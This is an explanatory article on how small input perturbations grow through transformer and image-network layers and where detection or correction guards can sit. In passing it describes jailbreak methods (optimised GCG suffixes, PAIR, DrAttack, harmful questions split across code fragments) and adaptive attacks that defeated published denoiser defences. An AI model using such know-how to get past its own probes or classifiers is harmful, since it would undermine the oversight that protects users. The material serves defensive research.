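# How input perturbations grow through a transformer's layers, and where to place a guard

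## What a perturbation, its growth and a guard are in a transformer

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all large language models in use today are transformers. It passes a text through a stack of layers and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. A small change to the text changes the numbers inside every layer. As it passes through the layers, the change can grow, shrink or turn into a different kind of change. People who want to protect a model against manipulated text have to choose where along this path to put the protection. Whether measuring the growth helps them choose depends on how growth and protection are defined, because a disturbance can be large at a layer but hard to recognise there, or easy to recognise but hard to undo.

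### From text to prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries. From then on the model keeps one vector per token, and each of its layers (32 in this case) adds something to it. That running vector is the residual stream. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, write one step as

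h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)

where h_l is the state that enters layer l and f_l is whatever the layer computes from it.

The function f_l has two parts. Attention gives each token's vector a weighted mix of information from the tokens up to that point, using weights that the model computes from the vectors themselves. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Many current models normalise the vector before each part, rescaling it to a standard length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that a layer's computation therefore depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length. After the last layer, the model normalises the final token's vector once more, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, and converts the scores to probabilities. The model writes an answer by picking a token, appending it to the text and running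 the stack again.

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) works out the derivative of each of these components in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Attention carries the altered content of one token into later tokens. The disturbance also shifts the attention weights, so later tokens gather information from different places. In every layer measured, both attention and the feed-forward part could enlarge a disturbance that pointed in the worst direction. Normalisation, by contrast, deletes the part of a disturbance that only lengthens the vector and divides the rest by the vector's length. The plain addition in the formula, called the skip connection, carries the whole disturbance forward, including the part that normalisation deletes from the layer's input.

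### Four kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is the difference between an altered input and the original, or between the internal states that the two inputs produce at the same layer. This definition covers perturbations that behave quite differently from one another.

Perturbations range upward from tiny continuous changes to the embeddings, which users can't make by entering text. Jaca and colleagues added random vectors with a length between 0.00025 and 0.0005 to the embeddings, because the size of a change to text can't be controlled that finely. At that scale, the shift in the middle layers is almost exactly proportional to the initial shift (the fitted exponent was 0.993, where 1 would be perfect proportionality).

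The smallest change a user can make to the input is to replace one token with another, which already moves the embedding by a discrete jump. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) approximates an infinitesimal step by swapping a token for one of its nearest neighbours among the embeddings. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six coarser, everyday kinds of corruption, from typos to shuffled tokens, in several small models. GPT-2's continuation differed from the original by a normalised edit distance of 0.51 when five percent of characters were mistyped, and by 0.13 when five percent of words were replaced by synonyms. These rates are not quite comparable, since mistyping five percent of characters affects far more than five percent of words. Typos also change how the text splits into tokens, so the altered and original states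 no longer line up position by position, and subtracting one from the other mixes the real change with the misalignment.

An attacker can also append an optimised suffix to a forbidden request, searching for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trace this family of attacks to greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses derivatives to guide the search. Derivatives alone are too rough for such a search. In a related attack, Chan and colleagues used them only to shortlist 50 replacement tokens at each position, then ran the model on the candidates and kept a swap only if it increased the model's error. These swaps disturbed GPT-2's outputs and internal states more than random swaps at the same positions did, so the number of altered tokens is a poor predictor of how much a perturbation will disturb the model.

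A rewrite can change the whole prompt. Wang and colleagues describe PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target model's replies, and DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into innocuous-looking pieces. Both produce jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. Many optimised suffixes are also jailbreaks. With a rewrite, there may be no original prompt to subtract token by token. A researcher can still compare the two states at a position such as the last token, but much of the difference there comes from the change in the text's meaning.

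A derivative can describe these larger changes poorly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, swapped a name or a token in a prompt and measured how much individual components contributed to the change in the model's output, first by exchanging the component's state and then by a derivative-based estimate. Across fourteen pairings of model and task, the average error in the estimates for the five most influential components was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects. For Llama 3.1 8B it was about 20 percent with swapped names and 53 percent with a random token in a factual prompt. Most of the error came from the curved response of the downstream layers. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) identifies normalisation as a further source, since its derivative is zero for changes that point along the residual stream. Both papers concern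 effects on the output, not the size of a perturbation at a layer. But a growth rate extrapolated from a derivative involves the same curved layers, so it may also be inaccurate for a swapped word.

### Measuring the growth

For a perturbation δ_l small enough that the derivative holds, one layer acts on it as a matrix:

δ_{l+1} ≈ J_l δ_l, with J_l = I + ∂f_l/∂h_l

J_l is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. The identity matrix I comes from the skip connection. The product P_l = J_31 ⋯ J_{l+1} J_l tracks a perturbation from layer l to the end of a 32-layer model, counting layers from zero.

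Such a matrix turns a small sphere of perturbations into an ellipsoid, stretching or shrinking the sphere along each of the ellipsoid's axes by one of the matrix's singular values. The gain of a perturbation is its length after some layers divided by its length before them. The largest singular value is therefore the largest gain that any infinitesimal perturbation can have. A randomly chosen perturbation usually has a much smaller gain, near the root mean square of all the singular values. An attacker can use optimisation to look for high-gain directions that a random perturbation would almost never hit.

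Fernando and Guitchounts also measure how many directions the stretching is spread across. They compute the effective rank, exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i is the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. The effective rank is 10 if ten singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and close to 1 if one singular value dominates.

Multiplying the largest gains of the layers gives an upper bound on a perturbation's growth, but it generally overstates that growth. Suppose one layer stretches a first direction by a factor of 3 and scales a second by 1/3, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a largest gain of 3, so the bound is 9, yet the two layers together return every perturbation to its original length. The network reaches the bound when the perturbation each layer stretches most comes out in the direction the next layer stretches most.

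Two published Jacobians may also measure different things. Fernando and Guitchounts pass one token's state through an isolated layer, which leaves out what attention moves between tokens. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, differentiates the states of a whole 16-token text together, so a disturbance at one token can affect another.

There is a further complication, which is that the residual stream itself gets longer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 across the analysed layers of GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. A perturbation with a gain of 4.3 has merely kept pace with the stream in GPT-2 small, while in Gemma-2-2B it has nearly tripled as a share of it. Since normalisation divides by the length of the stream, the share is closer to what the next layer works with. Farid accordingly subtracts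 the stream's growth, on a logarithmic scale:

log(relative gain) = log σ_l − log(‖h_{l+1}‖ / ‖h_l‖)

with σ_l the layer's largest singular value. The same division works for the measured gain of any single perturbation. A relative gain above 1 means that the perturbation has outgrown the stream that carries it.

Whether a perturbation grows in a trained network has to be measured, because the layers can both weaken and enlarge it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes two effects that alternate through the layers: normalisation weakens a perturbation of fixed size more when the residual stream vector has a larger norm, and the linear maps that follow can enlarge the perturbation again.

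### Where a guard can sit

A guard is any component, inside or outside the model, that detects or corrects a harmful or manipulated input. The earliest place for one is before the model, where an input filter examines only the text. Some of the first filters blocked text to which a language model assigned low probability. According to Wang and colleagues, this works against GCG suffixes, which are gibberish, but against little else. The next place is just before the first layer, where a guard can alter the embeddings.

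Inside the stack, a guard can be a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal states as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on one middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A score above a threshold triggers a countermeasure. In one version, inputs with uncertain scores go to a full language model for a second judgement. When that model was consulted on 8 percent of inputs, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe adds very little computation because the model computes those states anyway. Probes can use a late layer or several layers too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that can take the states of different layers side by side.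 A guard can also change the internal states, for example by removing a direction associated with harmful requests. After the last layer, an output classifier can check the text the model has written.

A guard can detect an attack or correct its effect, and a good layer for one may not suit the other. A detector returns a score without changing the computation, so it needs a layer where attacks and ordinary prompts look different. A corrector has to change what the model does next, so it needs a layer where changing the internal state changes the output. Researchers test for this with activation patching, which replaces an internal state with one from another run. A few defences both detect and correct. SmoothLLM, for example, scrambles several copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the answers, which both disrupts a brittle adversarial suffix and reveals it.

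### Early or late

A guard near the input can act while the disturbance is still small and before attention has copied it into other tokens. If the remaining layers will multiply the disturbance by five, a correction here can be a fifth the size of one made after them. An input filter can also stop a prompt before the model processes it. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) finds that the residual stream's length grows roughly exponentially and concludes that interventions at earlier layers can effectively reshape it. However, the paper measured the growth of the stream, not of a perturbation, and a perturbation that grew at exactly the same rate would have a relative gain of 1.

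One argument for a later guard is that an early one cannot use context the model has not yet processed. A word's embedding is the same in a chemistry lesson and in a request for a poison. The model adds context layer by layer, and by the later layers the perturbation may be larger and easier to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful question into harmless fragments scattered through computer code, which the model then puts together. These attacks often became detectable only once the model had begun to answer. The researchers replaced separate input and output classifiers with one that judged the answer together with the prompt. Hired attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries with the new classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 before. The new rate is about half the old one, but both counts are small.

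"Late" here can refer to tokens or to layers. The classifier in that comparison is late because it waits for more tokens of the answer, not for deeper layers of the guarded model. A probe that reads a middle layer while the model writes is late in tokens but only halfway through the layers. A perturbation also isn't always largest in the deepest layer. In measurements by Jaca and colleagues, small perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank towards the end.

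### Four layers and one direction

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference between growth and detectability. Along one direction in the residual stream, natural prompts scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an attack shifts the state by 0.3. Separability is the distance between the two groups divided by the natural spread within each, so it starts at 3. Four linear layers then each multiply the state's component along this direction by 1.5.

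| After layer | Shift from the attack | Natural spread | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.34 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 0.51 | 3 |

The gain is 1.5⁴, or about 5, but it doesn't help the detector separate attacks from natural prompts. If both groups follow bell curves, the detector's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random natural prompt) is about 0.98 at both the input and the exit. Growth would help only a detector that adds a fixed measurement error, because that error would matter less as everything else grew.

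The result also holds with many directions. The natural spread is then a covariance matrix Σ, and the best linear detector achieves a separability of √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). A linear layer J turns δ into Jδ and Σ into JΣJᵀ. If J is invertible, it cancels out and the separability stays the same. If J maps some directions to zero, the separability cannot increase.

So growth alone favours no layer for detection. The choice of layer depends on whether the layers treat the attack and the natural variation differently. If the attack still grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer but the natural spread grows by only 1.2, separability after four layers is 7.3. If the spread grows by 1.8 instead, separability is 1.4, although the attack's gain is 5 in both cases. Real layers can change separability because they are not linear. A probe confined to a few directions may also benefit when a layer moves unrelated variation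 out of them. Later layers add no information about the prompt, since the model computes every state from the embeddings, but they can put that information in a form that a small probe can use.

The gain does matter for a corrector, but whether it favours acting late depends on how the corrector's error scales with the shift. Suppose a correction at the input misses by 0.03, which the four layers grow to 0.15. A correction after the fourth layer that misses by 0.03 leaves 0.03, which favours acting late. But the late corrector has to remove a shift of 1.52, compared with 0.3 at the input. If it misses by the same tenth of the shift, it also leaves 0.15.

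## An image denoiser trained on the errors it leaves in late layers

The argument about where to correct a perturbation started with image classifiers, which take pixel values and return one score, or logit, per class. An attacker who knows the network's derivatives can change the predicted label by altering each pixel by an amount too small to notice. One defense is to remove the noise before classifying the image. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and found that the label could still be wrong after they removed most of the noise.

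The denoising network sat in front of an unmodified classifier, Inception v3. It estimated the noise in an attacked image and subtracted it, and it was trained to minimise the absolute pixel difference between the cleaned image and the original. For attacks that changed pixels by up to 16 steps on a 256-step scale, it cut the pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell from 14.4 to 13.8 percent. A cruder denoiser, which lost fine detail, left an error of 0.0360 but raised accuracy to 36.7 percent. For attacks of up to 4 steps, the cruder denoiser doubled the pixel error but raised accuracy from 14.5 to 51.4 percent, while the first denoiser raised it to only 20.0 percent.

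To explain this, Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's internal states layer by layer:

E_l = ‖f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Here x is the clean image, x_p the attacked or denoised one, and f_l(x) the state at layer l. E is measured relative to the length of the clean state, so its ratio between two layers is a relative gain. The error left by the denoiser started small but grew through the layers until, at the top, it was close to that of the untreated attack. The paper calls this growth the "error amplification effect". The error from random noise ended far lower. The curves average only 30 images from one kind of attack, but they do explain the odd accuracy figures.

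### What an early correction leaves behind

If r is the error that remains after the correction and G is the gain of the layers that follow, an error of size G‖r‖ reaches the output. If an output change smaller than m can't flip the label, the correction is safe once ‖r‖ is below m/G. For example, with G = 50 and m = 1, a denoiser that shrinks a perturbation from 0.10 to 0.04 removes 60 percent of it, about the same share as in the experiment, but the output error only falls from 5 to 2, so the label can still flip.

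G also depends on the direction of r. For a small r, the output error is Jr, where J is the classifier's Jacobian. If r has components a_i along the principal input directions of J, with singular values σ_i, then

‖Jr‖² = Σ σ_i² a_i²

A pixel loss does not depend on the σ_i, so it barely penalizes a small error component along a high-gain direction. Gain can differ greatly between directions. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the classifier AlexNet has a mean sensitivity of about 101 to adversarial perturbations and less than 2 to random perturbations of the same size.

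Suppose a network multiplies errors along one input direction by 10 and along a second, perpendicular direction by 0.5. One denoiser leaves an error of 0.2 along the first direction and none along the second, so the pixel error is 0.2 and the output error is 2. Another leaves 0.05 along the first and 1 along the second. Its pixel error is five times as large, but its output error is only about 0.7. An early guard should therefore be judged by the error it leaves downstream.

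### A late loss for an early guard

Liao and colleagues kept the denoiser at the input and changed its training loss to

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

where x̂ is the denoised image and l is a late layer. Training sends the derivatives of this loss back through the frozen classifier, so a leftover error counts according to what the classifier's layers make of it. One version used the last convolutional layer and another used the logits. The table gives accuracy in percent for attacks of up to 16 steps, computed either on Inception v3 itself or on a different network.

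| Defence | Clean images | Attack computed on the same classifier | Attack computed on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| Denoiser, pixel loss | 75.3 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| Classifier trained on attacked images | 76.9 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Denoiser, last convolutional layer | 76.1 | 67.4 | 71.8 |
| Denoiser, logits | 76.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |

The logit-trained denoiser brought the perturbation at the final layer close to the level of random noise, even though its images contained more pixel noise than the attacked images. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser removes some of the attack and adds a helpful perturbation of its own. That perturbation helps more than one classifier, since the same denoiser raised the accuracy of a different network, a ResNet, from 38.4 to 71.7 percent.

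So the measured growth was a reason to change the layer where training computed the guard's error but, on this evidence, not to move the guard itself.

The method then won the defence track of a competition at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference, finishing first of 107 entries with 95.3 percent accuracy averaged over all the submitted attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) also reports each defence's accuracy against the attack that reduced it most, which was 11.8 percent for the winner and 53.6 percent for the entry in 24th place. None of the attackers had designed their attack for a particular defence.

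### Attacks that pass through the denoiser

Liao and colleagues described some of their tests as white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the network, but the attacker knew only the classifier and not the denoiser, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Because such a denoiser is differentiable, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and used its derivatives with respect to the pixels to compute an attack. With changes of at most 2 steps per pixel, accuracy was 75 percent under an attack computed on the classifier alone and 0 percent under one computed on the combined network.

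Two months later, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) re-evaluated the guided denoiser and another defence from that year's CVPR, a computer vision conference. They used the original code and trained models, and allowed changes of up to 4 steps. Their adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, reduced the guided denoiser's accuracy to 0 percent and could get every image classified under a label the attacker chose. They argue that security against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence is not useful, because any serious attacker would consider that there might be one.

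The leftover-error argument doesn't rule this out. The error r depends on the attacker's perturbation δ, and training made Jr(δ) small on average over 210,000 attacked images, which were computed on classifiers without the denoiser. An adaptive attacker searches for the δ that makes Jr(δ) largest. The denoiser and classifier together would need a low gain for every permitted δ to withstand that search, and training on an average over known attacks doesn't enforce this. A fixed, differentiable guard at a late layer would have the same weakness, so the re-evaluation is not evidence for placing the guard late.

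Newer input denoisers have also proved less robust under stronger tests. DiffPure cleans images with a diffusion model, which adds random noise and then removes it step by step. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that DiffPure's accuracy on attacked images fell from 70.6 percent to about 46 percent under stronger tests, and to 16.8 percent once evaluators controlled for the randomness. In the paper's own measurements, such a model increased the distance between attacked images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64. With the random noise held fixed, however, it shrank a cloud of perturbed versions of one image from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The robustness that remained under fixed randomness correlated with the strength of this compression. A denoiser can therefore move every image a long way and still help, provided that it moves neighbouring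 images to nearly the same place and the classifier labels the results correctly.

### Denoising inside the network

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, moved the correction into the classifier. They noticed that attacked images produced strong activations in irrelevant parts of a network's feature maps, the grids of values that its layers compute. They added four denoising blocks to a 152-layer ResNet, one at the end of each main stage. Each block replaces the features at each location with a weighted average over all locations, a computation closely related to attention. It then passes the result through a small learned layer and adds it to the original features, because averaging also removes useful signal. When they left out the learned layer, accuracy under a 100-step attack dropped from 45.5 to 36.8 percent.

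They trained the whole network on attacked images, and the attacks could use derivatives through the blocks in both training and testing. The blocks raised accuracy from 52.5 to 55.7 percent against a ten-step attack, and from 39.2 to 42.6 percent against a 2,000-step attack. These accuracies are lower than the guided denoiser's 69.2 percent, but they are better evidence of robustness because the attacker could see the defence. Most of the robustness came from training on attacked images, and the blocks added about three points.

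Xie and colleagues also tested a ResNet with different numbers of blocks, counting an image as correct only if the network withstood each of the five strongest attacks from the 2017 competition. The ResNet scored 43.1 percent without blocks, 46.4 percent with four, and 49.5 percent with a block after every residual unit. The 2017 winner scored 0.04 percent. The gain from more blocks gives some support to spreading a correction through the network, but the extra blocks also added parameters, and the attackers had not designed their attacks for this network.

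Xie and colleagues didn't show that the blocks reduced the perturbation's growth by a particular amount. They found feature noise hard to compare across networks, because adding a block and retraining tends to change the scale of all the features.

### Growth under different distance measures

In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019) tracked perturbations through five image networks, with and without denoisers trained on pixel error. They measured the difference between clean and attacked states in two ways. The Euclidean distance, divided by the number of entries in the layer, stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped at the final, fully connected layer. The cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two states, rose or fluctuated in the convolutional layers and fell almost to zero in the final layer.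 The exception was ResNet V2-50, where the final Euclidean distance stayed comparatively low and the cosine distance remained large.

The two measures thus lead to opposite conclusions about which layer the attack grows in, and both have flaws. Dividing by the number of entries may produce part of the jump. If each of n entries differs by d, the difference has a Euclidean length of d√n, and dividing by n gives d/√n, which is larger in a small final layer. The cosine distance can be tiny at the logits even when the label has changed, if the two sets of scores share a large common offset.

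Yoon and colleagues also altered the final layer of one network, DenseNet-201. Replacing the fully connected layer with a convolution made little difference. Adding a nonlinearity after it changed the measured growth substantially, lowering the Euclidean distance and raising the cosine distance, but hardly changed the network's vulnerability. On one of the stronger attacks, accuracy with a denoiser fell only from 62.2 to 61.6 percent.

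Other studies disagree about which layers are responsible for the amplification. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) attributes it to ReLU layers, which set negative values to zero, and finds that convolutions counteract it. But a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so this effect can only appear in a measure other than plain distance. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) measured relative error and found that the most affected layer in four networks was always one of the first three.

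Recent results suggest that the growth is also uneven across layers. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared how much attacks grow at each step between layers with how much harmless changes, such as cropping, grow there. Across twelve pairings of dataset and network, at least one step exceeded the harmless range for 87.5 percent of attacked images and 3.6 percent of harmlessly altered ones. The largest growth factor made up 70 percent of the sum of all the factors. However, they used squared distances, which exaggerates the concentration. If nine of ten steps left the distance unchanged and the other multiplied it by 4.6, that step would make up 70 percent of the sum of the squared factors but only 34 percent of the sum of the unsquared ones.

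Growth helps detection here because the layers enlarge attacks more than they enlarge ordinary variation. Yun and colleagues built a detector that relies on this difference. When they set it to flag 5 percent of harmless inputs, it protected only 21 to 23 percent of images from an adaptive attack.

### From pixels to text

The leftover-error argument applies to any network whose later layers transform the error an early guard leaves, including language models. The guided denoiser's training method is harder to transfer because its loss requires a clean original for every attacked input, and a jailbreak written from scratch doesn't have one.

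Image attacks also have a size limit. If the guard and the network together have a gain of at most G, and the attacker can change the input by at most ε, the output can move by at most Gε. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that the limit made sense for images because changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt was, so researchers almost always leave the attacker's input unrestricted. Without ε, a low gain doesn't limit how far the output can move, because the attacker can make a larger change to the input. Even the bounded problem for images remains largely unsolved, according to Rando and colleagues.

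Discrete tokens make the 2018 attack harder to repeat, but they don't make a text guard safer. Rando and colleagues note that automated searches over text are inefficient and that the best attacks often come from human experts, so a failed automated attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a text guard than for an image classifier. A defender can still make continuous corrections after the model has turned tokens into vectors, as Gamma-Guard does at the embeddings of a guard model.

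## Random networks: when small differences grow or vanish with depth

How much the later layers enlarge a leftover error depends on their weights. This growth is easiest to calculate in an untrained network, whose weights are random. Researchers worked it out because very deep networks often failed to train, and they wanted to predict which ones would train. Their signal-propagation theory gives the average growth per layer of a small difference from little more than the variances of the weights and biases.

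### Signal size, correlation and the factor χ

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, extended a method that Poole and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. They studied a plain fully connected network, with no attention, skip connections or normalisation. Each layer computes

z_{l+1} = W φ(z_l) + b

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights in W are independent random draws with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of neurons per layer. The biases in b have variance σ_b². In a very wide layer each neuron adds up a great many small random terms, so the neurons' values follow a bell curve around zero, and the theory only has to track its variance.

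This variance is the signal size q_l, and it obeys the recursion

q_{l+1} = σ_w² E[φ(√q_l ζ)²] + σ_b²

where ζ is a standard normal variable and E is the average over it. The weights multiply the mean square of φ's outputs by σ_w², and the biases add their own variance. With a bounded function like tanh, the signal size settles at a fixed value q* after some layers.

The other recursion follows two inputs through the same network. Let c_l be the correlation between their states, which is 1 if the states are identical. Once both signals have size q*,

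c_{l+1} = (σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²) / q*

where u and v are normal variables with variance q* and correlation c_l. If c_l is 1, so is c_{l+1}, because identical inputs stay identical. The slope of the recursion at that point determines what happens to inputs that are nearly identical:

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²]

The squared distance between the two states, averaged over neurons, is 2q*(1 − c). When this distance is small, each layer multiplies 1 − c, and therefore the squared distance, by χ. The formula for χ has this form because φ multiplies a small difference at each neuron by the slope φ′, and the random weights then multiply the average squared difference by σ_w².

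If χ is below 1, small differences vanish with depth, and researchers call the network ordered. If χ is above 1, they grow, and the network is called chaotic. The boundary at χ = 1 is called the edge of chaos. Over 32 layers, χ = 1.1 multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by about 21, and the distance itself by about 4.6. With χ = 0.9, the squared distance shrinks to about 0.03 of its original value, and the distance to about 0.19.

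Larger weights raise χ, but a larger signal lowers it by pushing neurons onto the flat parts of tanh. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) puts the boundary at σ_w² = 1 for a tanh network without biases. A bias variance of 0.09 enlarges the signal and moves the boundary to σ_w² = 1.95.

### How long a difference lasts

The factor χ applies only while a difference is small. In a chaotic network, the difference stops growing once the correlation falls to a fixed value that is the same for every pair of inputs. A tiny change and a large one therefore end up equally far from the original if the network is deep enough. In an ordered network, both changes shrink away. In either case, the deepest layers no longer carry information about how similar the inputs were.

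Schoenholz and colleagues measure this loss with a depth scale ξ, the number of layers over which the gap to the final correlation shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7. In the ordered regime, ξ = −1/ln χ, which is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two sets of small images and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, or 57 layers in this example. Training also needs usable derivatives. Backpropagation multiplies the squared size of a derivative by the same χ at each layer, so derivatives vanish in ordered networks and explode in chaotic ones.

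On the edge of chaos, ξ is infinite, but even there only small differences survive intact. Caesar gives the next term of the recursion for ε = 1 − c:

ε_{l+1} = χ ε_l − κ ε_l²

where κ depends on the curvature of φ. With χ = 1 and κ = 0.02, a gap of 0.01 is still 0.0099 after 32 layers, whereas a gap of 0.5 has fallen to about 0.38. So a perturbation's gain depends on its size, and a gain measured with tiny vectors can overstate what happens to a large change.

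### Finite width moves the boundary

The results so far assume infinitely wide layers, where each layer multiplies a small squared distance by exactly χ. With N neurons per layer, the factor fluctuates from layer to layer, and in November 2026 Caesar calculated how these fluctuations move the edge of chaos. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Averaged over many networks, the squared distance stays the same, yet in most networks it shrinks, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The average doesn't fall because the distance grows a lot in the few networks where most of the factors are 1.1.

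More generally, the logarithm of the squared distance changes per layer by an average of

ln χ + a₁/N

where a₁ is negative, about −1.7 on the old boundary for a tanh network with a bias variance of 0.05. A typical network therefore preserves distances only if χ is slightly above 1, which takes a σ_w² that is larger by about 8/N. At width 64 the formula predicts a shift of 0.12, and simulations gave 0.14. Caesar also explains why earlier work disagreed about the shift. The calculations that found none had averaged over networks, while the simulations that found one had followed single networks.

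A network of width 64 on the old boundary shrinks squared distances by a factor of 14 over a hundred layers. At Llama 3.1 8B's width of 4,096, the same formula gives a reduction of only about 1 percent over 32 layers. The correction therefore matters mostly for narrow, deep networks, and skip connections would change the calculation anyway. In Caesar's training runs, the correction made no measurable difference to final accuracy. The gap between mean and typical growth is more likely to carry over to transformers, because a mean gain over many prompts could also depend on a few prompts with very large gains.

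### Skip connections keep differences alive

A transformer adds each layer's update to the residual stream, so a difference carries over even if the update does not depend on it. With fresh random weights, the change in the update points in a direction unrelated to the existing difference, so their squared lengths add. A block therefore multiplies the squared difference by 1 + a, where a is the factor by which the update alone would multiply it. Since a cannot be negative, the average difference cannot shrink in absolute size.

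The difference can easily explode, though. If a is 2, then 32 blocks multiply the squared difference by 3³², or almost 2 quadrillion. Multiplying every update by 1/√32 reduces the factor per block to 1 + 2/32 and the total to about 7, so the length of the difference grows by a factor of about 2.6. In a network of L blocks, multiplying the updates by 1/√L keeps the total below e², about 7.4, for any L.

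*Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) derives this kind of limit for a simplified transformer. Scaling the initial weights by depth has been standard practice since GPT-2, according to *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025). Budzinskiy and colleagues note that upper bounds on the worst-case growth multiply from block to block as well. *ReZero is All You Need* (Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) goes further than depth scaling and gives every update an initial weight of zero, so the untrained network returns its input unchanged. Bachlechner and colleagues trained 120-layer transformers this way. *Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) presents a later scheme that keeps the size of both outputs and derivatives constant through the network.

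### Normalisation slows the growth

Normalising the state before each update slows growth even without the scaling. Suppose that the stream starts with a squared length of 1 and that every update adds 1. The squared length then rises as 1, 2, 3 and so on, instead of multiplying. Since normalisation divides a difference by the length of the stream, update number k multiplies the squared difference by only 1 + a/k. The total after L updates is

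(1 + a)(1 + a/2)(1 + a/3) ⋯ (1 + a/L)

which grows roughly as L^a. For a = 1 and 32 updates it is 33, the same factor by which the stream's squared length has grown, so the relative gain is 1. For a = 2 it is 561, and the perturbation outgrows the stream by a factor of about 4 in length.

Alekseev (2026) derived the same kind of power law in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, using a full calculation that includes attention. When elementwise functions like tanh replace the normalisation, the growth becomes a stretched exponential, which is faster than any power of depth but slower than an ordinary exponential. The formulas matched measurements in deep vision transformers, but they assume that every token can attend to every other, which is not true of models that generate text from left to right.

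In the example with a = 2, the first eight updates multiply the squared difference by 45, and the remaining 24 multiply it by only about 12. The stream's norm is small at first, so each early update changes it more. Jaca and colleagues measured fast early growth in a trained model, and this calculation suggests that random weights can produce it too. Fast early growth is therefore weak evidence that training has made the early layers especially fragile.

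### Attention pulls tokens together

Attention averages over tokens, which makes their vectors more alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is Not All You Need* that in a network made only of attention layers, all tokens converge to the same vector at a doubly exponential rate. For example, the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.0001, 0.00000001 shrinks at such a rate because the exponent doubles at every step. This convergence is called rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1.

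Dong and colleagues identified skip connections as the main protection, but Noci and colleagues found that they protect less than this suggests. In their simplified transformer, the feed-forward part is linear and each token attends equally to all tokens, so attention adds a transformed copy of the average vector to every token. Their formulas are easier to read if we split the stream into the average over tokens and the deviations from it. Without scaling, attention and the feed-forward part each double the squared length of the average, but only the feed-forward part doubles that of the deviations. After L layers, the squared length of the average has grown by a factor of 4^L and that of the deviations by a factor of 2^L. The differences between tokens are therefore larger than at the start but make up a vanishing share of the stream.

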